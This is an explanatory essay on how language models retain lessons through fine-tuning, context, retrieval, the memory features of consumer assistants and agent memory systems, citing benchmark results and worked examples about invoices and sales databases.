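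The added sentences contain no new information about the invented world, but they state conclusions that the model would otherwise have to work out when answering. With plain fine-tuning, the model learns that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, and must combine the two from memory. With the articles in context, it must find both sentences among many others and combine them. After training on "gruds are rony", it only has to recall the conclusion. Training also makes the nonsense words more familiar, which may explain some of the lead over putting the articles in context. Training on the added sentences takes more computation than plain fine-tuning.

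Berglund and colleagues had found that adding data did not cure the reversal curse. The new training sentences differ in that they include the reversed facts themselves, so the model may be learning each direction separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs of this in models trained to fill in missing words anywhere in a sentence. These models could answer reversed questions, but their internal representations looked more like two separate entries than one fact that works in both directions.

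The format of the added examples matters too. Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, wrote 75 items of invented news, such as a new operation called "addiplication", defined as (x + y)·y. Larger Qwen 2.5 models answered questions about the news well with it in context, but poorly after plain fine-tuning. Park and colleagues then had each model write its own questions about the news and answer them with the news in context. Fine-tuning on these questions and answers, without the news, brought the larger models close to their in-context scores in mathematics and coding.

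But when the news stayed before the questions during fine-tuning, the models learned almost nothing. The news already made the answers easy to predict, so there was little error for training to correct. Fine-tuning on a firm's manuals could have the same problem, since a manual typically defines a term and then uses it for the rest of the chapter.

A more basic limit of the remedy is that someone has to anticipate how people will use the information. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) compares this with experiments on rats from the 1920s onwards. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored food and water as they explored a maze, but went straight to the right place when they later needed them. Models often fail to learn in this way from fine-tuning. Suppose a firm fine-tunes its assistant on old invoices, one of which mentions that a supplier closes in August.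 The assistant may get better at writing invoices but still not use this fact when someone asks who can deliver that month. It probably would use the fact if the old invoice were in its context.

### Tests on other models

Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, gave people and models the same task in 2025. They had to learn an invented ranking of five famous Americans by skill at chess, but saw only statements about neighbours in the ranking, each pair always in the same order. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek 67B remembered every statement perfectly, yet were at chance when the order of the names was reversed. Models with the statements in context did better, but not as well as the people. (The analysis left out the quarter of participants who hadn't learned the statements.)

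The many people who had worked out the full ranking and kept it in mind scored about ten percentage points higher than the others. When Han and McClelland put the ranking into the context as a single line, Llama 3.1 scored almost perfectly. This is another case of a model doing much better once someone had written out the structure it needed.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model from the newer Qwen3 family, with 4 billion weights, on 20 invented facts, one after another. One fact was that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. A model that can use this fact should know that a Zorvathine flask can't hold liquid nitrogen. Models trained on the same sentence over and over could often state the fact but not use it. Training on 24 varied examples, including rewordings and questions, largely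 closed that gap.

After being taught all 20 facts, the model trained on repeated sentences correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. Whether the model kept a fact depended heavily on how O'Neill and colleagues taught the later facts, and little on how they had taught the fact itself. Varied examples may help partly because they change the weights less.

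The original model scored 91%, under more generous marking, when it had the relevant fact in its prompt. This comparison favors context, though, because the prompt contained only the one fact needed. The problem may also be worse in a model this small than in larger ones. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that large pre-trained models have much less interference, since otherwise developers couldn't train them in several very different stages.

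Fine-tuning does better in some comparisons. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 open models invented grammars that generate strings of symbols, using up to 1,024 example strings. They tested whether a model gave correct new strings a higher probability than incorrect ones. Fine-tuning was generally better on new strings from the same grammar, and the two methods were equally good on strings from different grammars. Larger models did better than smaller ones when learning in context, but did no better after fine-tuning. The largest had only 13 billion weights, so fine-tuning's advantage might shrink in bigger models.

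These results are compatible with those of Lampinen and colleagues because the tasks are different. In the grammar task, the model learns a pattern that all thousand training strings illustrate, and it is tested on that same pattern. To draw a new conclusion from one fact, a model has to use the fact in a way that training never demonstrated. Fine-tuning seems better suited to the first task and context to the second, but none of the models in these studies is a leading model of late 2026.

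### Are weights the deeper kind of learning?

The fine-tuned models in these experiments can reproduce a sentence they were trained on but tend to fail when a question reverses it. This conflicts with the diary comparison by Xu and colleagues, which suggests that a lesson in the weights, unlike one in a note, is available in every situation.

This is evidence against the usual method of updating weights, but not against storing knowledge in weights. Models learn to reverse a sentence in context during pre-training, and that ability is stored in their weights. Training on inferences also shows that weights can hold the conclusions that plain fine-tuning misses. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) supports this view, since changing the setting in which a model learned a fact changed how the model could later retrieve it.

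So moving a note into the weights won't necessarily make a model understand it better, and fine-tuning on the note alone could leave the model less able to use it. Keeping the note in context doesn't guarantee understanding either, as Lepori and colleagues showed with their invisible word grids.

### Does context forget too?

Leaving the weights unchanged prevents catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense, but adding text to the context can still make a model worse at using the text already there. *When Context Sticks* (2026) cites an experiment by Coleman and colleagues in which Vicuna-13B, an early open model, correctly answered every question about a set of short stories when each story had its own context. Its accuracy fell to about 75% when eight stories shared one context.

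Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*, found that models retain what they learn in context better when practice is spaced out. They showed models sequences in which the current symbol sets the odds for the next, then switched to sequences with different odds. After a single block of practice, performance dropped sharply at the switch. Practice in five blocks, separated by other material, worked much better. On the harder sequences, Llama 3 8B scored 0.78 out of 1 right after practice and 0.79 after 600 steps of a different sequence. The best gap between blocks was 100 to 400 steps, and labelling each task also helped.

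A network that updated its weights by ordinary gradient descent fell from 0.58 to 0.45 over the same 600 steps. But this was a small network built for the experiment, so the result doesn't show that learning in context would work better than fine-tuning a language model.

Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, explain mathematically why tasks interfere. They analyse the simplified attention that can perform a step of gradient descent on house prices. Suppose the context first lists houses in a city where each unit of size costs 2, then houses in a city where it costs 4. This kind of attention has no way to separate the cities, so it averages them and estimates 3. In the simplest case, with long prompts, the error that this mixing adds for task t is

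‖(1/t) Σₛ wₛ − wₜ‖²,

where wₛ is the correct answer for task s and the sum runs over tasks 1 to t. For the second city, this is (3 − 4)² = 1. More houses from both cities would not reduce it. If the cities had similar prices, though, the earlier examples would help.

Ordinary attention can give more weight to relevant examples, so it need not average like this, but Li and colleagues found strong interference in a real model too. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, examples of classifying text as positive or negative, then examples of sorting news by topic. With one example of each task, adding the second task reduced accuracy on the first from 93% to 47%, slightly below chance. With 19 examples of each, accuracy still fell from 92% to 54%. The first task also reduced accuracy on the second from 74% to 58% with one example of each, but this effect disappeared with 19.

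Old information in the context can also make newer information harder to recall. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) gave 39 models a list that repeatedly assigned new values to 46 categories, then asked for either the first or the latest value of each. With 300 values per category, the models averaged 25% accuracy on the first value and 3% on the latest. Most of the wrong answers about the latest value were earlier values from the same category, and the models almost never made a value up. A larger context window didn't make models better at recalling the first value.

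Models varied widely around these averages. OpenAI's o1 recalled first values very well and latest values poorly, while Claude 4.5 Opus recalled both nearly equally well. Leading models also did well on StateBench when each new value simply replaced the last. The problem may therefore be fading, but it matters for an assistant whose context contains months of day-first dates and one announcement that the firm now writes the year first.

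Telling the model to ignore the old values may not be enough. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), an instruction to forget earlier values improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and models tended to give the value that came just before the instruction. Deleting the outdated text would be safer.

Forgetting in context doesn't destroy the old examples, so the model can use them again once the interfering text is deleted. Forgetting in the weights may also be partly a failure to reach information that is still stored. When O'Neill and colleagues examined facts that their model could no longer use, a typical fact's original sentence had kept 69% of the boost in probability that training gave it. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained something from a later fact. But deleting those later facts from the weights is harder than deleting a line of text.

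### Five practical differences

| | Facts in context | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | One statement can be enough | Many repetitions or examples | Few original facts, but many generated examples |
| Flexibility | Good for reversing and combining stated facts | Good for more of the same, poor for new uses | Good for the uses someone anticipated |
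| Durability | Lost when the text leaves the context | Lasts between sessions, until later training disrupts it | The same as plain fine-tuning |
| Interference | Similar or outdated text can intrude, but is removable | Later training can displace earlier facts and harm other abilities | Probably less forgetting, but still a risk |
| Cost per later query | The model processes the text each time, or reads it from a cache | No extra text to process | No extra text to process |

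Learning in context can require much less data than fine-tuning. In the chess experiment, models passed 90% accuracy on the original statements after two repetitions in context. People needed ten and fine-tuned models needed 35, though another fine-tuning set-up might have been faster. Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they taught Gemini an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. Learning in context worked better with few examples but hardly improved with more, whereas fine-tuning kept improving.

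Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at using context. After O'Neill and colleagues taught their model 20 facts with varied examples, its average score on a small set of general tests fell from 81% to 62%, and its accuracy at applying new facts in its prompt fell from 83% to 74%. A firm that fine-tunes a small model on its own records might therefore make the model worse at using notes in its prompt.

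Ghosh and colleagues point out that fine-tuning is expensive during training, while context is expensive during use. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, 100,000 tokens of old invoices add 80 cents to a query if they are uncached and 2 cents if they are cached. If fine-tuning on them cost $100 and worked equally well, it would pay for itself after 125 uncached queries or 5,000 cached ones, ignoring any extra cost of running a separate model. But if the firm changed its date format, it would have to pay for training again, whereas editing a line of text in the context would cost almost nothing.

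## What do retrieval stores and memory features keep?

A firm with ten years of invoices can't fit them all in a context window, so its assistant has to rely on retrieval. That works only if the search finds the right passages.

### How a search can miss the lesson

The harness first splits each document into passages, often a few hundred tokens long. This step can lose information. If one passage ends with "We buy our pumps from a firm in Ohio" and the next begins "It puts the month first", the second passage alone doesn't show whose dates it describes.

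An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Its training places texts with similar meanings close together. When a request arrives, the same model turns it into a vector q, and the search compares this with the vector p of each passage:

score = q·p / (‖q‖‖p‖)

The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The harness puts the k highest-scoring passages into the context.

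Suppose the firm ordered some pumps on 20 May and received them on 2 June. The supplier wrote the delivery date as 06/02/2026, which the assistant read as 6 February. An employee asks, "Why did these pumps arrive before we ordered them?" The store contains the explanation, "Our Ohio supplier puts the month first", but it shares no words with the question.

To keep the arithmetic short, let each vector have two numbers, one for how much the text concerns deliveries and one for how much it concerns writing dates. (Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and most have no such simple meaning.)

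| Text | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's question | (0.96, 0.28) | |
| "Pumps go to the north warehouse on arrival." | (1, 0) | 0.96 |
| "Write the order date on every delivery note." | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.94 |
| "Our Ohio supplier puts the month first." | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.54 |

If k is 2, the lesson never reaches the model. Raising k to 3 would fix this example, but in a real store thousands of other passages about deliveries might score higher than the lesson. The lesson looks relevant only to someone who already suspects a misread date and so has nearly solved the problem.

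Keyword search would miss it too. The standard method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Many systems combine it with vector search because it is good at finding an invoice number or a supplier's name, but neither method can connect early pumps with American dates.

### The limits of a single vector

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that vectors of a fixed length can't support every possible search. Suppose a store has n passages and a question might call for any k of them. Each possible group of k passages then needs a query vector that scores every member of the group above every other passage. If the gap between the two must be at least 2γ, the query vectors for different groups must lie at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of points can be that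 far apart, so

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ,

where C(n, k) is the number of different groups and d is the number of numbers in each vector.

With a gap of 0.2, a search that can return any 2 of a million passages needs vectors of at least 12 numbers. To return any 100 of them, it needs at least 425 numbers, and to return any 1,000, at least 3,296. The largest vectors in research have about 4,096 numbers, and web-scale search mostly uses vectors with fewer than 1,000.

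Weller and colleagues also adjusted the vectors directly to fit the correct answers, which no real search system can do, and still needed more than 18 numbers per vector to return any 2 of 100 passages. The theorem's minimum is 4. But an office assistant rarely needs an arbitrary group of a hundred notes, so the theorem alone is not much of an obstacle for it.

Weller and colleagues' experiments on real embedding models are more worrying. Their test, LIMIT, uses 50,000 short documents about invented people. Each document lists fewer than 50 things that one person likes, and each of the 1,000 questions asks who likes a particular thing, such as apples. Every question has two correct documents, and together the questions cover almost every possible pair of the same 46 people.

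Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100 results. When the store contained only the 46 relevant documents, the best model placed fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its top two. Training on similar questions barely helped. Vectors of 12 numbers can represent the 46-document version perfectly when fitted to the answers, so the models fell far short of what the theorem allows.

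BM25 was almost perfect on the full test because the correct documents contain the words in the question. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while that of Qwen3, an embedding model, fell by 39%.

LIMIT is unusually hard for vector search because each vector has to represent dozens of unrelated likes. A store of one-line notes should be easier to search, but a passage from a rambling chat may be just as hard. A language model that can read the documents themselves avoids this difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, answered every question correctly. A firm whose notes fit comfortably in the context may do better to skip the search.

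### Letting the model search

In the simplest form of retrieval, the harness searches once, using the user's request as the query. An agent can instead use search as a tool, read the results and try again with different words. In the pump example, it might open the delivery note, notice the Ohio address and search for "Ohio", which would find the lesson by exact match.

Claude's search of past chats works this way. In September 2025 the software developer Simon Willison asked Claude to list its tools and found one that searched past conversations for relevant material and one that fetched recent chats, optionally from a particular period.

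Repeated searches take more time and tokens. The agent also needs a reason to search, and a request to draft the Moreau invoice doesn't give it one. An assistant can avoid this problem by including a few important notes in every context.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remember

Besides saved facts and past chats, consumer assistants may keep background summaries and projects. A background summary is a description of the user that software compiles from many chats. A project groups files or notes about one piece of work. The table is based on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, as they stood in October and November 2026.

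| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | Saved memories, which the user requests or ChatGPT adds | Topics that Claude saves during a chat, unprompted or on request | Instructions that the user gives |
| Past chats | ChatGPT uses them when they seem likely to improve a response | Claude can search them on paid plans | Gemini can refer to chats in the user's saved activity |
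| Background summary | Updated continually from chats and other sources | Only in a few organisations that still have the older version | Insights that Gemini generates from past chats |
| Projects | Can have memory that stays inside the project | Each has its own memory | Notebooks hold source files that the user adds |
| What users can see | A high-level summary, which may leave things out | Every topic, with its text | A summary that some users can view and edit |
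| Effect of deleting a chat | Saved memories made from it may remain | Memories made from it remain | Gemini stops using it for personalisation |

OpenAI and Anthropic have changed when their assistants save memories, but in opposite directions. When ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, it saved facts only during a chat and relied on strong cues, such as the word "remember". OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the system that began to replace it in June 2026. A background process draws on many chats and keeps revising what ChatGPT remembers, including things the user mentioned only in passing. Claude used to update a memory summary every 24 hours. It now saves separate topics as the user talks, so if the user says a deadline has moved, Claude can use the new date in the next conversation.

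A background process can pick up a pattern that isn't obvious in any one chat, but it also determines how that pattern is described. In the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a ChatGPT user who had relied on saved memories as a "lightweight configuration layer" called the switch to a summary really disruptive. An exact rule, such as a date format, is probably safer kept in the user's own words. OpenAI lets some users switch back to the old list of saved memories.

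In November, Google added a summary to Gemini that shows users its memories. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reports that the summary sorts these memories into categories such as work, relationships and preferences. Users can correct or delete entries and see a history of changes. Google officially limits the feature to adult subscribers in the US, though Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the US.

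Users can tell any of the three assistants to remember something, but the software selects much of what is kept. Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics unless the user turns this on, and it never saves government ID or financial account numbers. Google, by contrast, warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its responses if Memory is on.

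The assistants also differ in how clearly they show that they have used a memory. Claude's searches of past chats appear in the conversation as tool calls, with links to the original chats. ChatGPT may list sources below a response, though OpenAI says the list may be incomplete. Gemini usually labels responses that draw on saved information, but the label is occasionally wrong, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

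Projects give users some control over where a memory applies. Inside a project, Claude uses that project's memory and the user's general memory, but nothing from other projects. What it learns there can still appear in chats outside the project unless the user keeps the project's memory separate. Programmers often use plain files for the same purpose, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes doing this with coding agents.

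### Tests of conversational memory

Researchers usually test these systems by asking them questions about earlier conversations. Di Wu and colleagues published one of the best-known tests, LongMemEval, in 2024. It has 500 questions, each with a long history of chats between a user and an assistant. Some ask for a single detail, while others require the assistant to combine several chats, work out when something happened or use the latest version of a fact. A few have no answer in the history, and the assistant should say so. The standard histories contain about 115,000 tokens each, and those in a longer version contain about 1.5 million.

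In a small trial with shorter histories, ChatGPT answered 58% of the questions correctly using its memory feature. The underlying model, GPT-4o, answered 92% correctly when it had the full history in its context. Most of the errors therefore came from what the memory feature saved or retrieved.

LoCoMo, which Adyasha Maharana and colleagues published the same year, uses conversations between two simulated people with invented lives. The original conversations averaged about 300 turns and 9,000 tokens, spread over up to 35 sessions. The types of questions are similar to those in LongMemEval, but some questions also need general knowledge.

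Scores have risen quickly. In December 2025 Chris Latimer and colleagues reported 91.4% on LongMemEval and 89.6% on LoCoMo for Hindsight, a memory system that stores facts about the world separately from the agent's experiences and opinions. Newer systems have little room to improve on these scores.

A model can score well on LoCoMo without a specialised memory system, because the conversations are short enough to read in full. In a 2025 paper, the memory company Mem0 reported 67% for its main system and 73% for a model with the whole conversation in its context, though Mem0's system used far fewer tokens. Letta, which also sells software for agents with memory, then reported 74% for an agent with ordinary file-search tools. The companies didn't use identical set-ups, so the small differences mean little, but an agent searching plain files was at least competitive with specialised software.

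OpenAI's own tests are closer to how people use ChatGPT. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, scores rose between 2025 and 2026 from 67.9% to 82.8% for recalling facts about the user, from 55.3% to 71.3% for following preferences, and from 52.2% to 75.1% for questions where the right answer changes over time.

### Why recall is not a skill

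A recall test might ask which date format the employee's firm uses. An assistant that replies "day-first" passes, even if it writes the next invoice month-first. OpenAI's preference test is better in this respect because the question doesn't mention the fact that matters. For example, a user who once said she was vegetarian asks for meal ideas, and the test checks whether the suggestions contain meat.

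Passing that test doesn't show that the model has acquired a skill. It could already plan vegetarian meals, and the memory only supplied the fact that this user needed them. Storing such facts is valuable and may be most of what people want from a personal assistant, but it doesn't address Patel's complaint that models, unlike his editors, don't get better at the work itself.

Reconciling invoices from suppliers with different date formats is a skill, and an assistant could recall every word of an earlier session on it without getting any better at it. In the pump example, no stored sentence contains the reason the pumps seemed to arrive early, so the assistant has to connect a fact about the supplier with an odd date in the ledger. To test for a skill, someone would give the assistant a series of new invoices with different errors and compare its performance with and without the accumulated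 memory, a comparison that *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes. Writing down useful lessons from attempts at a task is also harder than recording what a user said, because no one has stated the lesson.

### Stale, conflicting and misplaced memories

Stored facts go out of date. In an example from OpenAI, a user told ChatGPT that he was in Singapore and needed dinner. Long after the trip, he asked for a takeaway that was still open, and ChatGPT recommended places in Singapore. OpenAI's new background process can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Even with this process, ChatGPT lost about a quarter of the marks on OpenAI's tests involving the passage of time.

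A trip is an easy case because it has an end date. If the firm changes its date format and nobody tells the assistant, a background process can detect that the old note is wrong only from later documents that show the change. Copies stored elsewhere also delay updates. Google says that when a user deletes or updates an email that Gemini can read, Gemini's responses may not reflect the change until days later.

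Vector search handles contradictions badly because it compares texts by topic without checking whether they are still true. "We write dates day-first" and "We now write dates year-first" would have similar vectors, so a question about dates may retrieve both. The harness can date each note and prefer the newest, but this fails when the newest note covers only one case. If a customer wants the year first on one invoice, the note about it shouldn't change the date format on all the others.

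As a store grows, a correct note can drop out of the top results because newer entries score higher. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this "functional forgetting". The note is still on disk, but it no longer affects what the assistant does.

Models also use notes when they shouldn't. PersistBench, a benchmark from early 2026, gave 18 models stored notes about a user along with a new request. When the notes came from an unrelated part of the user's life, the median failure rate was 53%. When they revealed a belief or bias that a model might cater to, the median was 97%. The benchmark uses cases likely to cause these failures, so they should be much rarer in ordinary use.

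These errors make it hard to decide which notes should always be in the context. The day-first rule has to be there for invoices, but then it is also there when the employee asks for a letter to Chicago. Claude lets users turn memory off for a single chat, and Gemini can regenerate a response without personalisation, but both options depend on the user realising that a memory might cause a problem. A narrower note, such as "day-first on invoices to British clients", would prevent this mistake, but whoever writes it has to know where the rule stops applying.

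## How do agents carry lessons between episodes?

An agent working alone usually has to draw its own lessons. Suppose it has to report a company's March sales from a database it has never used. It finds a table called "orders", adds up the "amount" column and reports $4,150,000. A manager replies that this can't be right. On its second attempt, the agent discovers that the column is in cents, so the total is $41,500, and that $3,500 of this comes from cancelled orders, which have status 9. It reports the correct figure, $38,000. The harness then clears the context. If someone asks tomorrow how much the company refunded in April, what should the agent have written down to help it answer?

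### The basic loop

Nearly every design follows the same loop. The agent acts and receives feedback, such as an error message, a score or a complaint. The agent or the harness decides what to record and saves it outside the context. When a new task arrives, the harness selects some of what it has stored and puts it in the context. From time to time, the agent or the harness revises or deletes old entries. In slightly different symbols, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* writes the storage part of this loop as

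sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, eₜ; πₜ),

where s is the store, e is the latest experience and T is the update. The new element is π, the memory policy, which covers the rules or judgements that decide what to write, merge, retrieve and delete. The weights don't appear because they don't change.

### Early designs, from 2023 and 2024

The simplest design stores everything. After the March report, the store would contain both attempts, every query and result, and the manager's reply. This loses nothing, but the agent has to read a long record and find the lesson again on each later run. It is still a serious option, because *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that raw histories can support better learning than summaries.

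*Reflexion* (2023) introduced a much shorter kind of record. One component attempts the task, another scores the attempt, and a third writes a short explanation of what went wrong, which goes into the context of the next attempt. Here it might write, "I assumed the amounts were in dollars. Next time I should check the units." On household tasks in a text game called AlfWorld, this raised the success rate by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds. But the agent was retrying the same tasks, so the result is mostly evidence that it could correct its own mistakes, and weaker evidence that it would do better on new tasks.

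Reflections also accumulate, and the easiest remedy is to keep only a few. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) keeps the three most recent, so three more failures of any kind would push out the lesson about cents.

The simulated townspeople in *Generative Agents* (2023) recorded a continuous stream of observations. To choose which ones to retrieve, the harness gave each a score, which *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes as

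recency + α₁ × importance + α₂ × relevance.

The harness scores each note on recency, importance and relevance. Recency decays exponentially with time, a language model rates importance from 1 to 10, and relevance is the vector similarity used in ordinary retrieval. The harness rescales the three scores so that they are comparable, then adds them. With equal weights, and with the scores in that order, an old note that amounts are in cents might score 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.0, while a recent note that a query was slow might score 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.5. The importance rating helps an old but valuable lesson outrank recent trivia.

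These agents also periodically drew broader conclusions from their observations. Once the importance ratings of recent events totalled more than 150, the agent generated questions about what had happened and stored the answers as new memories, with pointers to the observations behind them. If the ratings averaged 5, this would happen after about 30 events. A database agent that had found amounts stored in cents in both the orders and refunds tables might conclude that the company stores all money in cents.

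*Voyager* (2023) stored working code. Its agent played Minecraft, choosing its own tasks and writing a program for each. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), a critic checked the result, and the agent retried failed tasks with the critic's feedback. Only successful programs entered the skill library, where later programs could build on them. The agent could also use the library in a new Minecraft world. A database agent could similarly store a function, monthly_sales, that leaves out orders with status 9 and divides the total by 100. The agent could then call it without repeating the reasoning, and a function for annual sales could call it twelve times. But monthly_sales wouldn't help much with April's refunds unless the agent read the code and noticed the division by 100.

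The agent in *ExpeL* (2023) first collected attempts at many tasks. A model then drew general insights from them by comparing failed and successful attempts at the same task, then examining batches of successes from different tasks, updating one list throughout. Comparing the two March attempts would show that the units and the cancelled orders were the differences that mattered. Examining a batch of successes might also show that the agent does better when it reads a table's documentation first.

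Agent Workflow Memory (Zora Wang et al., 2024) extracts routines from successful attempts. For example, it might record "find the table, check the units, exclude cancelled rows, add up, convert". This routine is easy to reuse on similar reports, but the method ignores failures, so it wouldn't record why the units need checking. It works best when tasks use a limited set of actions, such as clicking and typing on websites, because an agent that can run any command rarely repeats a fixed sequence.

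### Moving memories in and out of the context

MemGPT, from 2023, borrowed an idea from operating systems. A computer keeps the data it needs now in fast memory and the rest on disk, and moves blocks of data, called pages, between the two. MemGPT treats the context as fast memory and an outside store as the disk, and gives the model tools for moving text between them. During the March report, the model could save the database's long list of tables to the store, keep a line about cents in the context, and search for the list when it needed it again. The model decides what to move, but the tools and limits are fixed in advance. (Context Language Models go further by letting the model edit its whole context.)

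Mem0, from 2025, uses a language model to automatically extract facts worth keeping after an exchange. The system looks up similar facts already in the store, and the model then adds the new fact, updates or deletes an old one, or does nothing. Mem0 would be well suited to saving "amounts are in cents" if the manager had written it. But the manager only complained about the total, and the useful fact was in the agent's second investigation, so a system that reads only the conversation could miss it.

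Coding agents in 2026 mostly keep lessons in ordinary text files. Claude Code, for example, reads CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, and both people and the agent can edit it. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* describes these files as one form of a widely copied idea, that an agent manages its own memory. Lessons can also go in a skill, which is a folder with a brief description, instructions and sometimes scripts. The model normally sees only the description until it opens the rest. The database agent could put "orders.amount is in cents" in the memory file, which it reads every session, and put a tested script in a skill called "monthly sales report". This combines Voyager's stored code with written notes, but the agent still has to recognise which skill it needs.

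### Lessons from successes and failures

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, store short lessons about how to approach a problem. For each new task, the agent goes through five steps:

1. It converts the task into a vector, finds the most similar earlier task and puts the lessons from that task in the context.
2. It attempts the new task, considering at each step whether to use each lesson.
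3. The same language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct answer.
4. The model writes up to three lessons, about why the attempt worked if it was a success, or about how to avoid the mistake if it was a failure. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content.
5. The harness adds the lessons to the store, without merging or deleting any.

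Step 1 compares the new task with earlier tasks instead of searching the lessons directly, because a useful lesson may not resemble the task it helps with. The question about pumps that arrived before they were ordered shares almost nothing with a note about an Ohio supplier's date format. But it would closely match an earlier question about another impossible delivery date, and the lesson is attached to that question. The method only helps once the agent has solved a similar problem.

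Ouyang and colleagues tested the method on WebArena, whose tasks use working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum, and on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. They compared it with an agent that had no memory, with Synapse, which reuses records of past attempts, and with Agent Workflow Memory.

| Test and model | No memory | Synapse | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
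|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 35.4% | Not tested | 38.8% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 53.4% | Not tested | 57.4% |

ReasoningBank did best in every row, improving on the agent without memory by 3.4 to 8.3 percentage points, and it needed fewer steps. The gains were smaller on Mind2Web, where a task counts only if every step is correct. The best score was 5.1%, compared with 3.5% for the same model without memory.

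Learning from failures seems to help a little. On the 187 shopping tasks in WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. The difference between the last two is about six tasks. Agent Workflow Memory's score fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when Ouyang and colleagues gave it failures, presumably because a routine copied from a failed attempt leads the agent to repeat the failure.

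Retrieving lessons from more past tasks also lowered the agent's score, from 49.7% with one task to 44.4% with four.

An agent can get better lessons by attempting each task several times and comparing the attempts, because the comparison makes it easier to see which choices mattered. With five attempts per task, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on WebArena, measured on one randomly chosen attempt, rose from 48.8% to 51.8%. However, five attempts take far more compute than one.

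### Playbooks that grow item by item

Dynamic Cheatsheet, which Mirac Suzgun and colleagues published in 2025, keeps one document of strategies and code snippets. In its main version, the model rewrites the whole document after each question. The model can then merge and improve its notes, but it may also discard them.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of what it calls context collapse on AppWorld, a test in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps for email, payments and music. After 60 rewrites, the cheatsheet was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the cheatsheet to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent with no cheatsheet.

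Their own method, known as ACE, never asks a model to rewrite the whole document. It keeps a playbook of separate entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or harmed. One model plays three roles:

1. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context and notes which entries were useful or misleading.
2. The Reflector studies the attempt and the feedback, works out the cause of any mistake and marks the entries it used as helpful, harmful or neutral. It may refine its analysis over several rounds.
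3. The Curator compares the analysis with the playbook and proposes only what is missing.
4. Ordinary software adds the new entries, updates the counts and merges entries that are nearly identical.

The agent can practise on training tasks before the test, going through them up to five times. It can also learn during the test by doing each task with the current playbook and then updating the playbook.

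After the March report, the playbook might gain two entries: "orders.amount is in cents, so divide by 100" and "leave out status 9, which means cancelled". If the first entry later helps with the refunds, its count goes up and the second entry doesn't change.

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 open-weight model. One baseline fills the context with worked examples. Another, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. The finance column shows the average of two tests, labelling items in financial reports and doing calculations.

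| Method | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| No added memory | 42.4% | 69.1% |
| Practice first: worked examples | 46.0% | 69.6% |
| Practice first: GEPA | 46.4% | 72.5% |
| Practice first: ACE, with correct answers | 59.4% | 81.9% |
| Practice first: ACE, without correct answers | 57.2% | 77.1% |
| Learning during the test: Dynamic Cheatsheet, without correct answers | 51.9% | 65.4% |
| Learning during the test: ACE, without correct answers | 59.5% | 72.9% |

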